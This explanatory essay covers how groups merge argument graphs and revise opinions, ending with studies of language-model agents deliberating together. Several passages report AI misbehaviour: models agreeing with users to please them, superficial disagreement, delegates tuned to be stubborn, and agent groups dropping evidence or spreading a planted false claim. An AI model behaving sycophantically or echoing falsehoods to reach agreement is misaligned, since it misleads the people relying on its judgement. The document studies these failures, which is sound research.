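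In the example about spending, where Amara and Ben each call one argument self-defeating, [p]◇■q is true at the outset. No matter how the panel records *p*, it can take up *q* next and end with *q* in every preferred set, by recording that *p* defeats itself, if it hasn't already, and leaving out the charge against *q*. But [p]◇⧫p is false, because the panel may record that *p* defeats itself. No later step can remove that objection, so *p* stays out of every preferred set.

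The panel can reach the same graphs whichever of two arguments it takes up first, so ⟨p⟩⟨q⟩φ is true exactly when ⟨q⟩⟨p⟩φ is. Taking up the same argument twice doesn't add any graphs it can reach. But order does matter when different people control different steps. Suppose Amara thinks that *p* attacks *q* and Ben thinks that *q* attacks *p*, and that Amara decides how to record *p* while Ben decides how to record *q*. Whoever goes first has no attack to decide on, because only one argument is on the graph. Whoever goes second can record their own attack and omit the other, so Amara can make *p* win if she goes second, and Ben can make *q* win if he does.

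The logic contains a general law, ⟨p⟩[q]φ → [q]⟨p⟩φ, which means that whatever Amara can guarantee by going first, she can also bring about by going last. The converse fails, as her contest with Ben shows. A similar law, ◇□φ → □◇φ, holds when each side may choose which argument to take up. On a panel, whoever writes up the last argument can therefore decide the outcome without recording anything unfaithful, so the same person shouldn't always have that job.

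The outcome can also depend on who opens the discussion. *A Framework for Multiagent Deliberation Based on Dialectical Argumentation*, by Stankevicius and Simari, describes an early scheme for disputes between two software agents. One agent proposes a claim and the other tries to rebut it before an arbiter. If the proposer wins, the opponent must adopt the claim, but if the opponent wins, neither has to change anything. In one example, the agents argue about whether a car is expensive, and only one of them knows that it has been in a crash. If the agent that doesn't know about the crash proposes that the car is expensive and loses, it can go on believing so.

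In Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn's model, by contrast, the joint graph grows while each view V_a stays the same. The logic therefore describes the joint records that a set of fixed views allows, and cannot represent Ewa revising her forecast after seeing Chloe's figures.

A computer can work out whether one of these formulas is true, a task called model checking, even though the model allows infinitely many arguments, on the reasonable assumption that someone can always raise another. This is possible because a formula with *n* nested steps concerns only discussions in which the panel takes up at most *n* arguments. Under the usual semantics, an argument's status depends only on arguments that a chain of arrows connects to it, and in *n* steps the panel can build a chain only to arguments within *n* arrows. The computer can ignore everything beyond that distance. If each argument shares arrows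 with at most three others, for instance, at most ten arguments lie within two arrows of *p*, including *p*.

Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn state the requirement as each argument having finitely many attackers. But their method follows arrows in both directions, so each argument must also attack only finitely many others. A finite search can still take a long time, because each disputed attack doubles the number of graphs.

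The logic can also describe only a fixed number of steps ahead. It can express the claim that *closure* will survive the next three arguments, whatever they are, but not that it will survive however long people go on arguing. A council would like to know the latter before it installs the bollards. Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn leave that extension to future work.

### Choosing a joint graph by distance

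The panel still has to choose among the faithful graphs. The simplest choice is the union, which includes every attack that anyone supports. Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007), in *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems*, reject it with an example in which one participant sees an attack between two arguments and the other 999 see none, yet the union includes the attack. The opposite choice is to keep only the attacks that everyone recognises. Like the union, it is faithful in content but not in weight, because one person can remove an attack that the other 999 recognise.

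Coste-Marquis and colleagues look instead for the graph closest to all the participants' graphs taken together. The edit distance between two graphs is the number of arrows you would have to add or delete to turn one into the other. If everyone considers the same arguments, minimising the total distance amounts to a majority vote on each attack, and tied votes produce several graphs. Minimising the largest distance better protects the participant who is furthest from the rest.

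The method also works when people know different arguments. Suppose Dev has thought of a shuttle bus to the pharmacy but has rejected it because the council has no money for new services. Amara has never heard of the shuttle, but she knows that the council has just won a transport grant, which answers the complaint about money. If nobody disputes either attack, each graph takes in what the other person knows:

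grant → no money → shuttle

The shuttle now stands. A vote on the arguments each person already accepts would not have produced this result, because Dev had rejected the shuttle and Amara didn't know about it. When people disagree about whether one argument attacks another, the method marks the attack as unknown for anyone who hasn't seen both arguments, and counts "unknown" as half a step from either "yes" or "no".

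Coste-Marquis and colleagues prove that the merged graph keeps everything that nobody disputes, whichever way the distances are combined. It therefore meets the faithfulness condition, but can still reproduce the problem with verdicts. Suppose each of the five residents rejects *p* because of a different objection and thinks the other four objections are irrelevant. The graph with no attacks is one arrow away from each resident's graph, a total distance of 5. A graph with one of the objections matches one resident's graph but is two arrows away from each of the other four, a total of 8, and adding more objections increases the total. The closest graph therefore has no attacks, so *p* stands although all five residents reject it. Minimising the largest distance gives the same result, because every other graph is at least two arrows away from some resident's graph.

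### Which agreements survive

A group can also make the opposite mistake and reject an argument that all its members accept. Suppose all five residents accept *closure*. Two think that Dev's pharmacy objection is serious but that permits answer it. One thinks it is serious but that the pharmacy could deliver. The other two think it is no objection because there is a car park nearby. A majority vote on each attack keeps Dev's objection, which three residents recognise, but drops both answers, because only two residents support the first and one supports the second. The objection is then unanswered on the joint graph, so the panel rejects a plan that all its members support.

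This example follows the pattern of a proof in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017). Chen and Endriss asked which agreements a rule for combining graphs can guarantee to keep. They mostly considered rules that meet both halves of the faithfulness condition and are also independent and neutral. Independence means that whether an attack goes into the joint graph depends only on who supports that attack. Neutrality means that the rule treats all attacks alike.

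| What all participants agree on | Which rules are sure to preserve it |
|---|---|
| A set of arguments is conflict-free | Any rule that adds no unsupported attack |
| A set of arguments is admissible | Only the union, if the rule also treats participants alike and extra support never counts against an attack |
| An argument is acceptable | Only copying one participant's graph |
| A set of arguments is the grounded set | Only copying one participant's graph |
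| Something is in the grounded set | Only rules that let at least one participant veto attacks |
| No chain of attacks leads back to its start | Only rules that let at least one participant veto attacks |

The second and third rows need at least four arguments, and the fourth needs five. The last two need at least as many arguments as participants. Real discussions easily pass these thresholds.

The union would have saved the residents' plan, because it keeps both answers to Dev's objection. It fails when people accept the same argument for reasons that undercut each other. Suppose Amara thinks Dev's objection is serious but that permits answer it. Ben thinks drivers would forge the permits, but he isn't worried, because he thinks Dev can use the car park. Both accept *closure*. The union gives

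forgery → permits → pharmacy → closure

so forgery rules out the permits, Dev's objection stands, and *closure* falls.

Majority voting can also leave the panel with no argument it can jointly accept. Suppose Amara recognises the attacks *p* → *q* and *q* → *r*, Ben recognises *q* → *r* and *r* → *p*, and Chloe recognises *r* → *p* and *p* → *q*. Each attack has two supporters out of three, so the joint graph includes all three attacks, which form a cycle. Each person's own graph has an unattacked argument, but every argument in the joint graph is attacked, and its only admissible set is the empty one.

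These theorems concern shared acceptance, so they don't cover the fumes example, in which everyone rejects an argument. Coste-Marquis and colleagues also point out that if people all accept an argument only because none of them has heard the objection to it, the group is right to drop the argument once the objection comes out.

A rule can avoid the theorems' limits by comparing whole graphs instead of deciding one attack at a time. The panel could adopt whichever resident's graph is closest to the other four. That would preserve every verdict they all share, and no resident would be a permanent dictator, because a different set of views could lead to a different resident's graph. But in each case the panel would adopt one person's whole graph, which might leave out the others' objections. Chen and Endriss warn that rules based on distance can require too much computation, but this is hardly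 a problem for a small panel. Ten disputed attacks give only 1,024 faithful graphs, and a computer can check them all and discard any with a verdict that no resident holds.

Another idea is to let people decide the attacks they know most about, so that Dev would settle what counts as an answer to the pharmacy problem. But Chen and Endriss, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, a longer version of their work, report Li's result that such expert rights conflict with basic efficiency requirements if the joint graph must always have a stable set, meaning a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. One could also merge the sets of arguments that people accept, but Delobelle, Haret and colleagues (2016) note in *Merging of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* that this makes it less straightforward to produce a single graph.

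### Drawing maps from a live discussion

All these methods start from finished graphs, which few residents will draw. Software has helped with parts of that task for some years. ConsiderIt organises a debate into lists of pros and cons, and D-Agree uses an older kind of neural network to pick out arguments in large online discussions.

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) uses language models to map arguments during a live discussion. On its website, one person discusses a topic with two models while a third model moderates. A fourth updates a side panel with a summary, the points of agreement, the open questions and an argument map.

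The model is instructed to list each main claim and its supporting premises, but not to identify which claims attack which, so the map isn't yet an argument graph in Dung's sense. It may include counterarguments anyway, but nothing ensures that it will. If the council applied Dung's definitions to a map without attacks, it would accept every claim, including claims that contradict each other.

Twelve people tried the site and generally found the map easy to follow, though some wanted it to be more intuitive. Turkstra and colleagues didn't check the maps against the conversations, so they report no error rate. The site ran on models such as DeepSeek R1, which are now well behind the best, so newer models may produce better maps.

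Even a low error rate could matter, because one wrong or missing arrow can reverse a verdict. If the software misses the arrow from *permits* to *pharmacy*, *closure* is rejected. If a model gets each arrow right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every arrow right in only about 35% of ten-arrow graphs. Some of the errors would be harmless, but nobody could tell which without checking.

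Turkstra and colleagues describe another problem, which starts in the conversation. User feedback suggested that the models sometimes agreed with people to please them, or disagreed superficially to seem opposed. An accurate map of such a conversation would include objections that no person holds. If the council counts an AI participant as a supporter of an attack, those objections meet the right-hand half of the faithfulness condition. If the joint graph is meant to represent the residents, only their graphs should count.

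The test for faithfulness compares the joint graph with each person's own, so a single map of the whole conversation isn't enough. The council could use the software's map as a first draft and ask each resident privately, for every arrow on it, whether the first argument, if right, is a reason to reject the second. Ten arguments have 90 possible arrows between them, which is too many to ask about, but a draft might cut that to fifteen. Residents would also need a chance to add their own objections, since questions about the draft's arrows can't reveal one that the software missed.

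## How positions move when arguments are exchanged

In a real meeting, unlike in Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn's model, people change their minds. Their final positions depend partly on what they tell one another, which may be only their verdicts or also the arguments behind them.

### Averaging one another's estimates

Suppose Chloe puts the chance that closure would raise the street's takings at 0.8, and Ewa puts it at 0.2. Neither gives any reasons. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each of them replaces her estimate with a weighted average of both, and they repeat this round after round:

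new estimate = (weight on self × own estimate) + (weight on other × other's estimate)

The two weights add up to 1. Chloe gives herself and Ewa 0.5 each. Ewa gives herself 0.9 and Chloe 0.1.

| Round | Chloe | Ewa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| In the long run | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Chloe and Ewa agree on 0.30, not on the midpoint of 0.50. In each round Chloe moves half of the way to Ewa's estimate and Ewa moves a tenth of the way to Chloe's, so Chloe moves five times as far. Ewa's starting estimate therefore has five-sixths of the weight in the result.

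Whether that is faithful in weight depends on why Ewa yields so little. If she has thirty years' experience of the local trade, five-sixths may be about right. If she is just stubborn, she gets the same weight merely for being stubborn. The problem is worse with AI delegates, because an owner who can choose how much weight a delegate gives its own estimate has a reason to set it high. If Chloe also set her delegate to 0.9, the estimates would meet at 0.50 again, but they would take 19 rounds instead of 5 to come within 0.01 of each other.

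Averaging models predict more agreement than people reach. Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, cite a proof that repeated averaging always produces complete uniformity unless part of the group is entirely cut off from the rest. Yet researchers find lasting disagreement even in small groups where everybody talks to everybody.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen accounted for this by letting people stay attached to their initial views. In each round, a person's new estimate is a mixture of the DeGroot average and the estimate they started with. The share that goes to the average is their susceptibility. If Chloe and Ewa both have a susceptibility of 0.8, then

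- Chloe's new estimate = 0.8 × (0.5 × Chloe + 0.5 × Ewa) + 0.2 × 0.80
- Ewa's new estimate = 0.8 × (0.1 × Chloe + 0.9 × Ewa) + 0.2 × 0.20

They settle near 0.45 and 0.27, and more rounds won't bring them closer. A fairly small attachment is enough to prevent consensus, so a panel of such people would need another way to decide.

Bounded-confidence models explain lasting disagreement differently, by assuming that people average only with those whose estimates are already close to theirs. Suppose the five residents start at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and ignore anyone more than 0.2 away. The first three meet at 0.8, the other two meet at 0.15, and the two camps stay there. But in a simulation by Mäs and Flache, giving people a 1% chance of being open to someone outside their range was enough to merge the camps eventually.

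### Treating a verdict as evidence

Averaging a group's estimates always gives a result within their range, but sometimes the combined evidence supports an estimate outside it. Suppose Amara and Chloe both began at even odds, and each then saw independent evidence that raised her estimate to 0.8. Each woman's evidence favours the claim by four to one. Together, the evidence favours it by sixteen to one, so both should move to about 0.94, whereas averaging would leave them at 0.8.

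Someone who reasons like this takes another person's verdict as a clue to what that person has seen. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two such people cannot knowingly disagree if they have the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

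The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that is commonly known to include the actual one. Amara's information divides this set into pieces, and she must assign the event the same probability in every piece, because otherwise her probability wouldn't be common knowledge. Her probability is therefore also the event's probability over the whole set, and the same is true of Ben's. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability over the whole set, so their probabilities match.

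Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out regarding every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they hear each other's figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they had tossed the coin several times without knowing how often the other had, they would have to keep exchanging revised figures, because different amounts of evidence can lead to the same figure. Three heads in four tosses, for example, also gives 2/3.

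In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two people with a common prior and finitely many possible pieces of information will eventually reach the same probability by telling each other their current ones. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, explains that as long as they differ, each announcement rules out some possibilities for the listener, and the number of possibilities is finite. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also constructed cases in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for arbitrarily many rounds before suddenly agreeing.

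Aaronson remarks that hardly any real disagreements have gone this way. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly about probabilities, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic errors. The theorem also assumes that speakers are honest. It applies to Ewa's forecast of her takings, but not to how much the town should care about them.

### Two coins

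Even perfectly rational people can agree too early. Suppose Amara and Ben each look at a different fair coin, which the other can't see, and estimate the chance that the two coins match. Both say 0.5, as they would whichever side they saw, so they agree at once but learn nothing from each other's estimate. If they told each other which side they saw, they would know whether the coins match.

This could easily happen on the panel. The gas company is going to dig up either Mill Lane or Station Road, and only Ben knows which. The council would divert traffic along one of the same two roads, and only Dev knows which. Each puts the chance that the two plans clash at 50%, and they move on to the next item.

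Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, use a version of the coin case to ask when agreement is accurate, meaning that people have reached the estimate they would reach if they pooled everything they knew. They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. With no coins visible, guessing 0.5 gives an error of 0.25. Seeing one coin leaves the error at 0.25 and seeing both reduces it to 0, so a coin is useful only to someone who has seen the other.

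Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if this remains true whatever two people have revealed so far, they are nearly right when they nearly agree. Two residents who counted shoppers on different Saturdays probably meet the condition. Ben and Dev don't, because their facts matter only in combination.

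Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call cases like the two coins rare, and in their setting one exchange of figures almost always leads to the same answer as pooling the information. A slight change to the coins shows why. If both coins land heads 51% of the time, Amara says 0.51 after seeing heads and 0.49 after seeing tails, so Ben can tell which she saw. But he can do this only if she says "0.51" rather than "about half" and he knows exactly how the coins are weighted. People in a meeting round their figures, so a council can't rely on these cases being rare.

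### Exchanging arguments

Sharing arguments can change a group's opinions more than sharing only conclusions, and it can also move members further apart. According to persuasive-arguments theory, which the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed in the 1970s, people's opinions depend on the balance of arguments they know, and discussion changes that balance.

Suppose Amara and Ben each know two arguments for closure and one against. Their arguments for closure are all different, but they have the same argument against. If each argument counts as +1 or −1 and an opinion is their average, both start at 0.33. After they exchange all their arguments, each knows four for closure and one against, so both move to 0.6. Both are now more in favour, even though they agreed from the start and neither pressured the other. If they had exchanged only their opinions, an averaging model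 would have left them at 0.33.

Mäs and Flache built this into a simulation. Each simulated person holds a fixed number of arguments, and their opinion is the average of those arguments. In each conversation, a person adopts one of their partner's arguments and, if it is new to them, forgets an old one. People are more likely to talk to those with similar opinions (homophily), and a setting controls how strong this tendency is.

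In one run of the simulation, 100 people all began exactly neutral, each with five arguments for and five against, drawn at random from thirty on each side. A few chance conversations tipped some people slightly one way and others slightly the other. Because homophily was very strong, they then mostly met people who had tipped the same way. After 30,000 conversations, almost everybody was at one extreme or the other, in two camps of about equal size, even though nobody in the simulation ever tries to differ from anyone else. When Mäs and Flache varied the strength of homophily in groups of 20, every run with weak homophily ended in consensus, and splits became common only when it was strong.

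They also tested the idea on 96 people in groups of eight, who had to decide where between two towns to build a leisure centre. Each person received three arguments, two for one town and one for the other. Everybody then had three conversations by computer with people who leaned the same way, then four with people who leaned the other way. Some groups exchanged only opinions, some only arguments, and some both.

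During the first three conversations, opinions moved further apart in the two conditions where people exchanged arguments, but not where they shared only their opinions. During the last four conversations, opinions converged in all three conditions, and faster where people exchanged arguments. By the paper's estimates, participants in all three conditions ended less divided than they began, although a council that stopped the groups after three conversations would have concluded that arguing increases division.

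The researchers arranged the arguments so that like-minded people could hear new points only for their own side. They also dropped 6 of 18 sessions because the initial arguments hadn't produced the intended opinions. So the experiment is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary discussions work this way.

### Facts that only one person knows

A group could correct its members' one-sided information if they said everything they knew. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups do this. Students in groups of four chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

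In some groups, every student read all the information, and 83% of those groups chose A. In the others, each of the four students read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good points, a different two for each student, so the group as a whole still had all eight. This is called a hidden profile, because the group can see which option is best only by combining what its members know. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although the researchers had warned the students that others might have information they lacked.

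Discussion generally made the groups' choices worse. In the groups whose information favoured B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. Afterwards, students in the hidden-profile groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which every member had known from the start. In another version, Stasser and Titus divided the initial support between B and C, hoping that disagreement would make people search harder, but this didn't help. The seven hidden-profile groups that chose A all had at least two members who favoured A before the discussion.

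Part of the explanation is probability. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all five panel members know has an 83% chance of coming up, while one that only Ben knows has a 30% chance. Stasser and Titus add that people prefer to mention points in favour of what they already want. Persuasive-arguments theory thus works well when the unmentioned facts support the way a group is leaning, but when those facts oppose that leaning, the group often never hears them.

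In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three judged which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about facts they all knew, but only the amount of discussion about facts that not everyone knew affected the quality of their decisions. Mentioning such a fact doesn't always improve a decision, however, because people tend to discount information that goes against their first preference.

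### A consensus that more information would dissolve

Full information would have brought most people together in the student election, but it may divide a panel whose members want different things. In *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025) simulate groups whose members agree only because they don't yet have the information that would lead them to disagree.

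Each group has six members, split into two camps of three, and discusses three options. With all the information, one camp would rank the options A, C, B and the other would rank them B, C, A. There are 90 arguments, 30 for each option, and each member starts with a random 15. Members talk in random pairs, passing on one argument at a time, and each listener judges an argument by what it means for their own camp. The discussion ends when all six favour the same option or when that has become impossible.

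A setting called divergence, *d*, controls how far apart the camps' interests are. Option A is worth 1 + *d* to one camp and 1 − *d* to the other, B is worth the reverse, and C is worth 1 to everyone. On the panel, A might be closing the street all week, B leaving it open, and C closing it on Sundays.

Suppose Dev is in the camp that would benefit most from an open street, and *d* is 0.2. Full closure is really worth 0.8 to him, Sunday closure 1.0 and an open street 1.2. By chance, he has heard three-quarters of the case for full closure, half of the case for Sunday closure and two-fifths of the case for an open street. The options therefore appear to be worth 0.60, 0.50 and 0.48 to him, and he sincerely concludes that full closure would suit him best. If *d* were 0.6, the same arguments would give 0.30, 0.50 and 0.64, and he would correctly favour an open street. So people are more likely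 to know from the outset what is good for them when their interests are far apart.

Stein and colleagues compare two styles of argument. Advocates argue for whatever they currently like best. Diplomats do too, unless it is the option their listener likes least, in which case they usually argue for their own second choice. This is how often each kind of group reached consensus in 1,000 runs:

| | Interests close (*d* = 0.2) | Interests far apart (*d* = 0.6) |
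|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 95% | 8% |
| Diplomats | 16% | 41% |

When interests are close, members' first impressions are mostly noise, and one option will have more supporters by chance. Advocates argue for it until everyone is convinced, even if it is the worst option for half of them. Diplomats don't press an option on anyone who ranks it last, so one or two such members can stop the majority from growing.

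When interests are far apart, members start out with mostly accurate views, and advocates just confirm them. Diplomats from opposite camps can't recommend their favourites to each other, so they talk about a third option, C, which is everyone's second choice. Eventually they may hear so much in favour of C that they all mistake it for their best option. This differs from a compromise, in which people knowingly accept less than they want.

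Groups that mixed advocates and diplomats generally fell between all-advocate and all-diplomat groups, and the pattern held when only four or five of six votes were required. Starting everyone with more arguments made consensus less common among advocates and more common among diplomats, because their first impressions were then more accurate.

An ill-informed consensus passes the test of endorsement. If the council asked Dev in private, he would accept the plan and mean it. The council could detect the problem only by giving him the arguments he had missed and asking again. Stein and colleagues don't say that such a consensus is always bad, because in an emergency a quick decision may be worth more than an accurate disagreement. That defence applies poorly to a street closure, since Dev will learn how it affects him soon after the street closes.

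The simulation can't show how common this is among real people. Its members never doubt an argument or think of a new option, and Stein and colleagues gave them interests that must conflict. So they could never reach a solution like closure with an exemption for permit holders, which satisfied all five residents in an earlier example.

### Running the exchange

These findings bear on decisions that a council, or the programmer of a group of agents, has to make before anyone speaks.

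**Order of speaking.** In the averaging example, Chloe and Ewa revised their estimates at the same time and agreed on 0.30. If Chloe announces her revision first in each round and Ewa responds to it, they end at 0.25. If Ewa goes first, they end at 0.31. Each ends further from her original estimate when she revises first. Having people write down their revised verdicts simultaneously avoids this, much as Bentham's proposal did for votes. It also seems sensible to ask for facts before verdicts, because people who have declared a preference tend to look for support for it.

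Small groups of like-minded people can help members work out their case, but the leisure-centre experiment suggests they should meet the other side before anyone records a considered view. Among AI agents, the program controls whose answers each agent receives. If it passes on only similar answers, it creates the homophily that split the simulated population.

**Number of rounds.** Many programs stop a discussion as soon as the answers match. A group following that rule could stop at an ill-informed consensus when one more round would have revealed disagreement, and it is likely to stop before facts that few members know come out. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), teams of three doctors diagnosed imaginary patients, and they brought up what they all knew earlier than what only one of them knew. A better rule is to stop when a round produces no new arguments.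 Extra rounds of sharing only verdicts are no substitute for exchanging arguments, since they can bring people's figures together without adding any reasons.

**Asking for unshared information.** An AI mediator could help here without knowing much about the subject. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a language model improved groups' accuracy on a hidden-profile task, although it had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right answer. The model was designed to address information overload, unequal participation and premature agreement. Another method is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the option the group is starting to favor. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

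The wording of the request also matters. If the chair asks whether anyone knows of a reason the roadworks and the diversion might clash, Ben and Dev can both honestly say no, so the chair has to ask each of them what they know about the roads.

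## What happens when language models deliberate with one another

Suppose all five residents send language models to the meeting as their delegates. The models give and revise their answers over several rounds, and the group is meant to reach a position that draws on all the information its members started with. Researchers can test whether it does more precisely with models than with people, because they control what information each model starts with and can rerun a discussion with one thing changed. They have found that groups of models often lose much of the evidence they began with and, on at least one reasoning task, agree far more often than people do.

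### Facts that drop out of the discussion

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DelibTrace, a test that follows individual facts through a discussion. It uses 1,044 news stories on contested issues and 710 everyday moral disputes from Reddit that had divided readers. In one dispute, someone has stopped reminding their boyfriend to renew his passport and plans to go on holiday alone if he forgets.

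For each case, the language model GPT-5 broke the background text into atomic facts, which are short, checkable statements that make sense on their own. After merging duplicates, it had about 12 facts per dispute and 16 per news story. It marked about eight in each case as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change how a person judges the issue. It then sorted the facts into four overlapping sets, each resembling what one person might know.

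Each agent received one of these sets and an assigned yes-or-no stance on a question such as whether the person in the dispute is in the wrong. It wrote an opening post, then rewrote it in each of three rounds after reading other agents' latest posts. In a fully connected network, each agent read every other agent's posts. In a chain, it read only its neighbours' posts, and in a tree, it read those of the agent above it and up to two below.

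Wan and colleagues measured retention, the share of the original facts that still appeared in at least one agent's latest post. They also measured how divided the agents were, using stance entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of agents taking each stance. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy for five agents is 0.97 if they split three to two, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0 if they are unanimous.

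The entropy fell as the rounds went on, and so did the number of facts. This is how many of the critical facts the fully connected groups had lost after three rounds:

| Model used for all the agents | Moral disputes | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 23.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 21.7% | 28.3% |

GPT-4.1 did even worse in chains and trees, while the other two models did about the same in every network. Wan and colleagues reported a full range of 21.7% to 72.4%.

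Some of this loss comes from rewriting alone. GPT-4.1 agents that revised their own posts three times without reading anyone else's lost 19.2% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 67.8% when they read one another's. Reading and answering other posts therefore seems to cause most of the loss.

The program's design also contributes. Once discussion began, each agent saw the question, its own last post and the others' posts, but no longer saw its original list of facts. It had to reply in one paragraph. The instructions asked it to keep its facts and the details, but once a fact was missing from every current post, the agents could not recover it. A person could still remember it, as Dev will remember the walk to the pharmacy even if he leaves it out of his last speech. The experiment tested models without a record of their original facts, so it doesn't show that they would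 lose as much with one. GPT-4.1 may have done worst because it writes tersely. When asked to describe news articles briefly, it averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

Wan and colleagues also report how well each agent kept its own facts, and these losses are worse, at 60.5% to 84.8%. But on this measure, an agent's score also drops when it learns facts from others. An agent that kept all five of its facts and learned five more would score only 50%.

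The facts that remained tended to be the more general ones. In the panel's case, the group might keep "closure would be hard on disabled residents" but lose Dev's particular problem, getting to the pharmacy, and so lose the reason that permits would help. GPT-5 judged that the facts still present anywhere in the group after three rounds would give a misleading picture in 64.5% of the moral disputes and 58.4% of the news stories, up from 31.0% and 33.9% after one round. The facts that every agent still mentioned were misleading about 90% of the time or more.

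This can change verdicts. Wan and colleagues picked disputes on which nearly all people had agreed and which a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts, but groups of agents got 19.2% of them wrong. Groups were also easy to deceive. When one agent received a false claim as its evidence, the claim appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs, even though GPT-4.1 could identify every such claim when it had the full article.

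GPT-5 did nearly all the judging in this study. It wrote the facts, decided which were critical, and read the posts to see which facts remained. Three people checked samples of this work. They agreed with GPT-5's labels 90% of the time on which facts a post contained, but only 77% of the time on which facts were critical, and they often disagreed with one another on the second question. They did not check the judgements about misleading pictures. The finding that facts disappear is therefore better supported than the findings about how much the missing facts mattered.

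A council could easily overlook this kind of loss. By the last round, no delegate's post mentions the missing fact, so a joint statement that omits it is consistent with all the final posts. Finding the omission requires comparing the statement with the residents' initial views.

### More agreement than among people

To find out whether models agree too much, researchers need to know how often people agree in the same discussion. Tengfei Shao's *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* uses records of groups that discussed the Wason card task by text chat. In this task, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7, and participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only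 a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4.

Shao replayed 100 of these discussions with agents. Each agent received one real participant's starting answer and instructions to defend it, because without them a model would often just solve the puzzle. The agents could post a message or pass, and each then gave a final answer. A group reached full consensus if all its final answers were identical, whether or not they were right.

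The human rate turned out to depend on what to do about silence:

| Whose final answers count | Human groups in full consensus |
|---|---|
| Everyone's, using the last answer on record for each person | 24.0% |
| Those that people actually submitted (98 groups) | 52.0% |
| Those of people who posted at least one message | 57.0% |
| Everyone's, but only in the 45 groups where everyone posted | 51.1% |

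About a fifth of the participants never posted. If three members of a group reach the same answer through discussion and a fourth, who started with a different one, never posts, the first rule keeps the fourth person's original answer and records no consensus, while the third rule leaves that person out and records a consensus. Either result could be wrong, because a silent member may have been persuaded, may still disagree or may have left. On a panel, the council can ask silent members for their answers.

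Agents were silent only 0.2% of the time, so the fairest comparison is with the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke. Of those groups, 51.1% reached full consensus. Agents built on DeepSeek's V4 Flash model reached it 85.2% of the time in ordinary chat mode and 95.6% of the time in reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Turning off the rule that stopped discussions early made little difference.

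Shao also tested the agents with their messages hidden from one another. In chat mode, full consensus fell from 87% to 31%, so most of that agreement came from exchanging messages. The messages also raised the share of groups agreeing on a wrong answer from 4.7% to 32%. In reasoning mode, consensus was 91% even without messages. Those agents mostly abandoned the answers they were supposed to defend and found the correct one separately, perhaps because the puzzle is famous.

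Shao also replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with the words "maple", "birch", "lantern" and "candle", keeping the logic the same. Groups in reasoning mode still agreed 98.7% of the time, but 74% of all the groups agreed on a wrong answer, compared with 12% on the original. The reworded rule sounds less natural, which may have made it harder. Even so, someone who saw only that the agents agreed could not have told which version they had been given.

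Shao chose the comparison with the 45 groups after seeing the results. The planned comparison covered all 100 groups and found an even larger gap, but that gap includes the effect of silent members. How far the result extends beyond this puzzle is also unclear. When Shao replayed a classroom discussion among 20 people about using AI in hiring, the agents kept to their assigned opinions more firmly than the people had kept to theirs. That test was very small, but it is a reason not to assume that models always agree too much. Wan and colleagues saw agents converge on contested questions, but they hadn't told the agents to defend their starting positions.

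### What pulls the models together

One common explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. Another is conformity, its tendency to go along with a majority. Agents may also drift towards what their underlying model would have said anyway, which researchers call prior anchoring. Experiments can partly separate these explanations because they predict different results.

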